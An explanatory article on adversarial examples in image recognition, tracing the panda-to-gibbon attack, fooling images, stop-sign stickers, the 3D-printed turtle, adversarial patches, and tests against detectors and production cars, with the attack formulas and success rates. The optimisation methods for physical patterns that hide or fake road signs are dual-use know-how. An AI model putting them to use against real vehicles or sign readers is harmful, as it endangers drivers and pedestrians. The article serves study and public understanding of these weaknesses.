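# Adversarial Examples as Evidence in Popular Critiques of AI, 2015 to 2019

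## What is an adversarial example, and how did a panda become a gibbon?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. In 2014, three researchers at Google made the best-known one by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to a person, but an image-recognition program that had labelled the original a panda labelled the altered copy a gibbon, with a confidence above 99%. Between 2015 and 2019, the panda appeared repeatedly in books and essays arguing that machines do not understand what they see, often beside a stop sign that a program had read as a speed limit and a toy turtle that another had labelled a rifle. How much these pictures can prove depends a good deal on how researchers made them.

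The term "adversarial example" dates from 2013. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the notes to a keynote lecture, recalls coining it while helping to write the paper that first showed the effect on modern image classifiers. Similar attacks are older than the term. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, begins his timeline with a 2004 paper on fooling spam filters, and the security researcher Battista Biggio and his colleagues published attacks on neural networks a few months before the 2013 paper appeared. Researchers have never settled on one definition. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred a wider one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. His examples included a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model had tagged only as "material".

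### Labels, confidences and gradients

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier receives an image as numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. It passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce 1,000 scores, one for each label, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. The label with the highest percentage is the classifier's answer, and that percentage is its confidence.

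A confidence of 99% is a label's share of a total that must add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, not a measured 99% chance that the label is right. The list of 1,000 labels has no entry for "none of these", so even when a picture fits none of the categories, one label will still rank first, sometimes with a very large share.

A classifier's scores depend on its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, explains both training and attack by asking how a score changes when one number changes slightly. During training, the image stays fixed and the weights change. Suppose the image shows a banana, and for one weight the rate of change in the banana score is −3. Raising that weight by 0.0001 would lower the score by about 0.0003, so training lowers the weight instead. It adjusts every other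 weight in whichever direction raises the score. The list of these rates for all the weights is the gradient.

An attacker reverses the procedure, keeping the weights fixed and computing the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, this gradient shows whether raising it would increase or decrease the score for a given label, and by how much. Anyone with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. An attack that uses full access to the weights is called a white-box attack. As Karpathy points out, someone who can see only the output scores can still estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and observing how the scores change, though this takes far more tries.

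### Photographs, patterns and objects

The pictures that critics later used come from three rather different experiments, and they do not all show the same failure.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a classifier labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change, or perturbation, that would make it give a particular wrong label they had chosen. This is called a targeted attack. Finding the very smallest perturbation exactly is too hard, so they approximated it. Their program minimised the sum of two penalties, one for the size of the change and one for missing the chosen label. It repeated the search with different weights on the two penalties until it found a small change that produced the chosen label.

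For the published figure, Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, which labeled every altered picture "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The figure shows each original beside its altered copy, with the difference between them in the middle, magnified ten times because it would otherwise be too faint to see. They say they picked the photographs at random and did not select the best results afterwards. They also report that their search found an adversarial example for every sample on every network they studied.

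In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the classifiers were simply bad at handling noise, using handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. When they added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% right. Computed perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%. The perturbations also had some effect on other networks. The team trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit collection, then gave the second network the digits they had altered to defeat the first. It misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size, a small effect. When the team made the perturbations about two thirds larger, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

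A fooling image is a picture that looks like noise or an abstract pattern to people but that a classifier labels as a familiar object with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated such images with an algorithm modelled on evolution. Their program kept the best image found so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At each step it copied one of these images, altered the copy at random, and ran the copy through AlexNet. The copy then replaced the stored image for any class in which it received a higher confidence score.

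The results depended on how the program stored its images. When it stored them pixel by pixel, they looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, only 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with a confidence of 99% or more, and the median across classes was about 22%. When it stored each image as a small formula that computes colour from position, which favours symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. These images had some features of their classes. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the images would be recognisable. Their explanation was that evolution needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the other 999, not a whole object.

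They also tried to fix the problem by adding a class for fooling images, retraining the classifier, and evolving new images against it. The ImageNet classifier's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of the same process made no difference for a digit classifier.

Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* compares two results: a change too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's label for an image, and a change that leaves nothing recognisable can keep the label the same. A critic could use either as some evidence that a classifier's categories differ from ours. But only the first produces an adversarial example in the narrow sense, because an unrecognisable "fooling image" has no correct label for the classifier to get wrong.

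A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a sign with stickers, that fools a model through a camera. The stop sign and the turtle are examples, as is a printed patch that made classifiers output "toaster". The alteration has to keep working when distance, angle and light change. Some physical examples target a detector, a program that finds the objects in a scene and then labels each one.

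### The panda, step by step

The search of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation that they named the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the image as a row of numbers, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the classifier's weights. J is the cost, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label and which training is designed to reduce. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the image, a list of how much the cost would rise or fall with a small increase in each pixel value. "Sign" discards the sizes and keeps only the directions, +1 or −1. The small number ε (epsilon) sets how far each pixel value moves, and η is the resulting perturbation.

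The classifier was GoogLeNet, a deep network from Google trained on ImageNet. It correctly labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the cost for that photograph and label, kept only the signs, multiplied them by 0.007 and added the result to the photograph. This changed every red, green and blue value by the same tiny amount, some up and some down. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

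The attack on the panda was untargeted, meaning that nobody chose "gibbon" in advance. The only label in the formula is the correct one, so the formula pushes the image away from "panda" without pushing it towards any other label in particular. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen "ostrich" as their target. The fast gradient sign method is fast, but other methods can use smaller perturbations. *DeepFool* (2015) presents a search that turned one photograph into a "turtle" with a visibly smaller perturbation than the fast gradient sign method used for the same result.

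The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows a square of coloured static between the two pandas. The static was computed from the photograph, its label and GoogLeNet's weights, though it looks random. It also looks much stronger than what the researchers added to the photograph, because the square shows the pattern of signs before it was multiplied by 0.007, which made it about 143 times weaker. GoogLeNet labelled the static alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

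An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their epsilon of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of such a file, after GoogLeNet has converted the whole numbers to its own scale. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article on popular misconceptions, Goodfellow writes that the team changed the 32-bit numbers that go into the network, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version used for publication.

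The arithmetic supports Goodfellow on the scale of the perturbation but leaves some doubt about whether saving the image would erase it. If GoogLeNet's scale runs from −1 to 1 (an assumption, though it fits the remark about the smallest bit), one step in the file is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and the perturbation is nine tenths of a step. A file stores only whole steps. A program that rounds to the nearest whole number would turn the perturbation into a full step and so keep a version of the pattern, while one that drops fractions of a change would erase it. Goodfellow gives no test of a saved file in the article. If he is right, the "gibbon" that readers saw in print was the original panda, and anyone who copied it from a web page and gave it to GoogLeNet would not have been repeating the experiment.

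Because the change was finer than anything a camera would record, the correct label could not have changed, and researchers did not need to ask a person what the altered picture showed. Goodfellow later called this set-up a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. He did not regard it as a model of a real security threat, since a real attacker has no reason to keep the change small.

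### Why tiny changes add up

Before the panda paper, the usual guess was that deep networks fail this way because they are so complicated. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial inputs might be scattered through the space of possible images like the rational numbers among the reals, close to every ordinary picture but so rare that a test never hits one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue for a much simpler explanation.

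A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. An attacker can raise the score by slightly increasing each input that has a positive weight and slightly decreasing each input that has a negative one, so that every change pushes the score up. If there are n inputs, the weights have an average magnitude of m, and each input changes by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n.

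Some made-up but reasonable numbers show the effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and epsilon is 0.007, each input contributes a change of only 0.00007, but together they move the score by about 10.5. If the changes stay the same size but their signs are chosen at random, most contributions cancel. The typical shift is then only about 0.03, because the sum of random contributions typically grows with the square root of their number (about 388 here). In a model with two labels, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds by more than 36,000, while a shift of 0.03 changes them by about 3%.

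Karpathy gives an example small enough to check by hand. His model has ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the starting inputs give a score of −3, or a probability of about 5% for the label. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 5 to it, and the probability rises to 88%. These changes have to be fairly large because there are only ten inputs, but an image has so many that tiny changes to each are enough.

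Although a deep network as a whole is not linear, engineers build it from parts that are linear or nearly so, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues contend that the network therefore behaves much like a linear model over short distances. Several of their results fit this view. A method that assumes linearity reliably fools deep networks. When they moved an image further along the computed direction, the wrong labels held over a wide stretch, which would be unexpected if adversarial examples lay in tiny scattered pockets. When a deep digit classifier and a shallow, nearly linear one both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. This agreement suggests that the networks have learned roughly the same weights, which would help explain why a perturbation computed for one network often works on another.

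Less linear models were less confident in their mistakes. A network of radial basis functions, units that respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and the team's attempts to train deeper ones went badly.

The number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation, though. An ordinary picture's score is a sum over the same 150,528 inputs, so it may well grow with image size as much as the attacker's contribution does, in which case a bigger picture gives the attacker no advantage. Karpathy trained several linear classifiers on ImageNet pictures, all with the same number of inputs, and found that those with smoother weights were harder to fool than those with noisy weights, though they also tended to be less accurate.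 How easily a model is fooled therefore also depends on what it has learned to respond to, and later research has studied features that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

### Simple models fail too, and training helps a little

The linear account implies that adversarial examples should also affect models outside deep learning, and they do. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest statistical classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% wrong after they applied the fast gradient sign method with an epsilon of 0.25. That perturbation is a quarter of the full range between blank paper and solid ink, so it is easy to see, but people still read the digits without trouble. Karpathy did something similar with photographs. He made a linear classifier answer "goldfish" by adding a fraction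 of its "goldfish" weights to a picture, though that classifier got only 3% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. He concluded that the results "are also not a 'flaw' in Deep Learning", and that most of them involve pictures and deep networks because pictures are fun to look at and deep networks were the best classifiers around.

The two error rates on 3s and 7s measure different things. The 1.6% measures average-case reliability, which is how well a model does on the inputs it ordinarily meets, including unusual ones that nobody designed, though ordinary test digits cover only the more typical of these. The 99% measures worst-case robustness, which is how well a model does on inputs an opponent has chosen to defeat it. A model can do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second, and no one could have predicted the 99% from the 1.6%.

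The panda paper also contains the first practical defence, adversarial training. The program keeps computing new adversarial examples against the current state of the network and trains on them, correctly labelled, along with the ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network for handwritten digits, and the error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size was almost useless, leaving the error rate at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, as expected given that random changes tend to cancel out. Adversarial training also cut the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network did a little better still.

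When the trained network did get an altered digit wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate was also measured against only one attack on small pictures of digits, and a cleverer attack might raise it. Four years later, Goodfellow wrote that a defence's measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because it comes from a test against one particular method. By then the strongest defences also tended to lower accuracy on ordinary images. He calculated that one defended ImageNet classifier was a better choice than the undefended model only if at least 7.1% of the incoming pictures were expected to be attacks.

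## How were stop signs and other objects made to fool machines, and would a car have been fooled?

The panda's perturbation was too small for any camera to record. To fool a model through a camera, an attacker needs a bigger change that keeps working when the camera moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio took a first step in 2016, when they printed altered pictures on paper and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them through a phone camera. They did not vary the angle or the distance, whereas a camera in a moving car films a road sign from a slightly different place in every frame.

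In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tried to make a change that would keep fooling a classifier as a car drove toward it. They chose road signs partly because the threat is plausible, since an attacker who can't get into a car's computer can still alter a sign. Signs are also plain, which makes changes hard to hide, so the team made theirs look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

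### Stickers computed for many views

Their program looks for a single pattern, δ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + averageᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The last term is the most important. Each xᵢ is a photograph of a stop sign, taken from various distances and angles and in different light, and the team made further variants by cropping the photographs at random and changing their brightness. f is the classifier, and y* is the wrong label the team wanted it to give, such as "Speed Limit 45". J is a loss, as in the panda formula, but here it grows as the output moves away from the wrong label. Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern so that it lies on the sign as it would in photograph i. The program minimises the average of J over all the photographs, so a pattern that works from only one spot lowers that average very little.

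M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. It excludes the background because an attacker does not control what stands behind a sign. To decide where to put the mask, the team first let the program alter the whole sign under a penalty that favours a few large changes over many small ones. They then drew a mask in the shape of graffiti over the areas where the changes were concentrated. The term ‖M·δ‖ measures the size of the pattern, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalised.

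NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't make. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour matches any of them, so a low score means that the pattern will print roughly as computed. The team borrowed the score from Sharif and colleagues, who had fooled face-recognition systems with patterns printed on spectacle frames.

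The team made a poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded stop sign. It also made stickers for a real sign, either lettering in the style of graffiti or black and white blocks that the team called abstract art.

### What the stickers fooled

The team attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN was a small network trained on American road signs. Its training collection has 47 types of sign, but some have far fewer examples than others, so the team kept only the 17 most common. It classified 91% of its test photographs correctly. GTSRB-CNN used a published design and was trained on German signs, but the team had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in the collection with photographs of American ones. It scored 95.7% on its test set and 99.4% on 181 stop-sign photographs of the team's own.

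Both attacks were white-box. Each classifier takes a small picture filled almost entirely by a sign and cannot find signs in a larger scene, so the team cropped every photograph and video frame by hand before classifying it.

For the lab test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and got the unaltered sign right from the same position. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove straight towards it at 0 to 20 mph. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The percentages below are the shares of pictures that received the chosen wrong label.

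| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen wrong label | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Poster with an altered arrow, right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

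The classifiers had much lower confidence in these labels than GoogLeNet had in its "gibbon" label. With the abstract-art stickers, LISA-CNN's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%. From five feet away at 45 degrees, it was 37%, compared with 31% for "Stop". The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within ten feet of the sign, and in four of those the classifier correctly output "Stop".

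Eykholt and colleagues also tested stickers on household objects against Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. It classified a microwave oven with a sticker as a phone in 90% of the test positions, and a coffee mug with a sticker as a cash machine in 71.4%. It never labelled the mug with the sticker correctly.

### The turtle and the toaster

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, also searched for a change that works on average over many views, an approach they named Expectation over Transformation. They applied it to whole objects. Their program rendered a computer model of a turtle at different angles and distances, in different light and against different backgrounds, and adjusted its surface colours until a standard ImageNet classifier gave the renderings the label they wanted. They then printed the turtle on a commercial 3D printer,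 and the classifier gave it the chosen label over a variety of angles and lighting conditions. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the classifier recognised the unaltered turtle every time, so the shape and the printing did not cause the error.

The researchers chose the label "rifle", just as the makers of the stop sign chose "Speed Limit 45", so the turtle is not evidence that the classifier associated turtles with guns. Athalye and colleagues' claim is also limited to the range of views they chose to simulate. Eykholt and colleagues, working at the same time, pointed out that simulated views can miss physical effects that real photographs capture. They also noted that the turtle was a small replica, whereas they had altered existing full-sized signs.

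In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues put a sticker next to an object instead of altering the object itself. They computed a round design that pushes a classifier towards one label wherever it appears in the picture, without knowing the rest of the scene, the lighting or the camera angle. When they laid a printed copy on a table in front of a camera, the classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch is large and conspicuous, and the team noted that defences built against tiny changes might not stop it.

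That 99% is the classifier's confidence in its label for a single photograph and does not measure how often the trick works. The set-up also makes the attack easier. A classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so a patch only has to outweigh everything else in view. A detector, which labels each object separately, could in principle label the sticker a toaster and still label everything else on the table correctly.

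### Did cropping do the work?

Everything described so far fooled classifiers. A car needs a detector, because the sign is only a small part of what its camera films and has not been cropped out. In July 2017, shortly before the stop-sign paper appeared, a group at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that detectors were safe. They printed perturbed stop signs, simulated a car driving past them, and found that YOLO, a widely used detector, still detected the signs. They suggested that the camera's changing distance made the patterns ineffective.

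The same group then tested the new stop signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, with their ordinary settings on the photographs and videos that Eykholt's team had published, and on higher-resolution copies that the team sent them. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones, and most of their misses came when a sign was still small in the frame. Lu and colleagues thought the difference from the classifier results was too clear to need a significance test.

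They gave several reasons, all to do with cropping. A sign cropped to its edges and resized looks much the same from 10 feet as from 40, so a pattern that still works after this procedure has not really been tested against changes in distance or angle. The cropped pictures were also only 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, nearly all of them sign. Each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64, or 4,096, so an attacker has fewer pixels to change in the cropped picture. Detectors place their boxes inaccurately, so the pattern would appear in a different part of the box from one frame to the next. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop had removed.

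Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical worry. Adversarial examples must be rare among all possible pictures, or classifiers would not do so well on ordinary tests. If a pattern kept fooling a network as the distance and two viewing angles changed, the network's errors would have to be arranged in an orderly way across all those views, and it was hard to see how that would happen. Perhaps training on many views of each object had that effect, but they preferred the simpler explanation that the crop had removed most of the change in view, so that there was nothing to explain.

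Eykholt and colleagues partly answered this with a test in which a program cropped the pictures at random, guaranteeing only that most of the sign stayed in the frame. The abstract-art stickers then produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, down from 100% and 80% in the lab. But LISA-CNN still misclassified 90% of the pictures, and GTSRB-CNN misclassified all of them. Careful cropping had therefore helped the attackers get the particular label they wanted, but mattered much less for causing an error. The randomly cropped pictures were still mostly sign, so this test does not show what a detector would do with a full scene.

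Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet made an object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. They put "currently" in brackets in the title of their paper.

### Signs made for detectors

By the summer of 2018, two groups had made objects that fooled detectors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their method to YOLO v2. This detector divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all, and gives each box a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to push the "stop sign" probability below the detection threshold in every box. The team's program therefore repeatedly found the box with the highest stop sign probability and lowered that probability, while moving and rotating the sign at random within the scene. This made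 up for much of what cropped images of the sign leave out.

Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames when a poster covered it and in 85.0% when it carried two rectangular stickers. Outdoors, the figures were 72.5% and 63.5%. The team also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns. It missed the poster sign in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor frames, and the stickered sign in 58.9% and 18.9%. The stickers worked especially badly when part of the sign was out of frame.

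These recordings began 30 feet from the sign. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in less than a second, so its driver or software should already be braking by then. The test therefore leaves out most of the distance over which a car would need to notice the sign.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) started from much farther away. They targeted Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. They computed a pattern that pushes all the proposed regions towards a wrong label at once, averaging over simulated views with the technique used for the turtle. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters intact so that people could still read it.

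The team stood each altered sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph, filming through the windscreen with a phone. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the sign designed to pass for a person as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, labelled it a person in 190, and detected nothing there in the other 214. It never recognised the sign designed to pass for a sports ball as a stop sign in 445 frames. It labelled a third sign, designed to cause any error at all, a bird in 6 of 367 frames and did not detect it in the rest.

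This experiment involved no cropping, so the simpler explanation that Lu and colleagues preferred cannot account for the result. Some patterns can fool a detector throughout a long approach.

The changes on the successful signs are obvious, and Chen and colleagues expected people to notice them without being fooled. Fainter versions did poorly. The detector mislabelled the faint "person" sign in 13% of the indoor photographs, compared with 87% for the strong one. The team had full access to that detector, and the signs were much less effective when they tested the indoor photographs on others. Six of the seven other detectors in their results recognised the third sign as a stop sign in all 15 photographs. Results for the "person" sign varied more, with one detector recognising it as a stop sign in only one photograph and another in all 15. Chen and colleagues added that many real systems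 probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector, and asked why a system built for safety would care about detecting sports balls.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked a detector on its own, while a car would combine its detector with other steps and probably act on a majority of frames. They also left open whether their signs could defeat such a complete system, though they thought it important to find out.

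### Tests on real cars

Carmakers do not publish the weights of their sign-reading models, so an attacker has to compute the pattern against a different model and hope that it also fools the car's. Security researchers call this a black-box transfer attack. The results on Faster R-CNN and the other detectors show how unreliable it can be.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested adversarial signs on a production car. They worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and believed that theirs was the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They used speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could not recognise any other kind, so the question of whether stickers on a stop sign would have fooled most sign-reading cars of those years hardly arises.

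The team generated about 1,500 altered speed signs to fool their own classifiers. They showed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from many angles, and kept the roughly 100 that most reliably fooled a different classifier. They chose a final set from these by hand and printed it at full size. They then placed the prints among ordinary signs on a test track in the Negev desert and drove the car several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, recording the sign reader's output. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the reader, and those did so on almost every lap.

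The 40% success rate applies to signs that had already come through a long selection, so a typical computed sign would presumably do worse. The rate also depends on what the team counted as a success. They included cases where the car read an altered sign as the speed they had aimed for, and cases where the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored the sign, because they considered that a reasonable response to tampering. That choice suits an attacker who wants to plant a false speed limit, but it leaves out a form of success for one who wants to hide a real limit.

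In February 2020 the security company McAfee described a cruder trick in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). Its technicians stuck a strip of electrical tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, the cameras in two Tesla models from 2016 read the limit as 85, and both cars sped up. Their camera system, EyeQ3, made by the Israeli company Mobileye, passed speed limits to the cruise control. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, and that McAfee did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists.

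In the tape experiment, unlike the stop-sign ones, a car acted on the misread sign. But the trick worked only on old equipment. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* reports that it failed on Teslas with the latest version of the Mobileye camera, and that the newest Teslas of the time no longer used Mobileye and did not seem to read signs at all. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced a plan to fix the older cars. The tape is also a different kind of evidence about machine vision from the computed patterns. A longer middle bar makes a 3 look a little more like an 8, so this error is closer to an ordinary misreading than reading a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" is.

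The broadest test came later, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), for which Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five candidate models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but do not reveal which four they tested or which car gave which result. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, giving five pairings of car and sign. The team took the three published attacks that had shown some ability to carry over between detection models, including the sticker method of Eykholt's group, and rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. They computed each attack against two stand-in detectors, which made 30 combinations, and tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

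In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect in any run. In the other two, the same car failed to show a stop sign in all three runs. One of these two successes used the method of Eykholt's group, computed against Faster R-CNN. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers report an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its inventors' own test, but it fooled none of these four.

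A later version of the famous stickers has fooled a production car, one of the two in this test that could read stop signs. It did not fool the other, and no attack fooled any car's reading of speed limits. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by the five brands, although the team tested at most one model from each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show its driver the right sign at the right moment. Whether the car would also have driven through the junction depends on what else it uses to decide, and on the driver.

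The low rate may be partly because some cars store a sign once they detect it and keep it until they have passed its position, which a test on single frames cannot show. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs to succeed only once.

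The team turned this into a formula. A car that can normally detect a sign from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs a time t to store a detection has about m = d/(v·t) chances to store the sign as it approaches. If an attack hides the sign with probability p at each chance, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability pᵐ. An attack that creates a false sign with probability p at each chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign 96.9% of the time, although an average over single frames would give both attacks 50%.

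Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks again and tested them outdoors on research detectors, this time with full access to the detectors. The method of Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but the formula reduces this to 6.6% for a whole approach. Another attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

These reduced figures are rough estimates. Multiplying the probabilities treats each chance as independent, but an attack that has just worked from 20 metres may well keep working from 18. The result also depends heavily on t. The team knew only that one second was long enough, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For a car at 25 mph and a sign visible from 30 metres, that range gives roughly 3 to 54 chances.

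The fact that cars store signs cannot fully explain why attacks failed either. All six attacks on stop-sign reading failed against the one car that did not store signs, while the car they fooled did store them. Some attacks must have failed because their patterns did not carry over from the stand-in detector to the car.

In their tests on cars, Wang and colleagues only tried to hide signs, but their formula suggests that false signs are the greater danger. For the one method they assessed in both forms, they estimate a success rate on unfamiliar detectors of 64.2% for a false stop sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one. All of these figures are for detectors, so they can't be applied to a driving system that reads signs with a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together.

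## How did the pictures reach the public?

Critics later used the panda to argue that such machines do not understand what they see, and the paper that introduced it, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, already contains a version of that argument. Discussing the 2013 experiments, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of sham housefronts meant to impress a passing visitor, because the classifiers work on pictures that ordinarily occur and fail on pictures that hardly ever would. They also found the results disappointing because engineers often used a network's internal numbers to measure how alike two pictures look to a person, and that measure must be faulty if a network puts two indistinguishable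 pictures in different classes.

A few pages later, the same three researchers called the criticism of deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial examples "somewhat misguided". A shallow linear model cannot give the same label to everything close to a training picture and still tell different pictures apart. A deep network can, at least in principle, because of a theorem that a network with enough units in one hidden layer can approximate any function to any desired accuracy. The researchers added that the theorem does not establish whether training will find the right function, and that ordinary training does not require the function to resist adversarial examples.

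These passages are consistent because the Potemkin village metaphor describes what trained networks had learned by 2014, while "somewhat misguided" refers to what networks of this kind could learn. Most writers who discussed the panda picture repeated some version of the first claim and left out the second.

### The first headlines

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on 21 December 2013. Six months later KDnuggets, a news site for data scientists, covered it in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), by Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University. Bi described the altered photographs accurately enough, then asked readers to imagine the same blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking. She also wondered whether similar images might fool the human brain.

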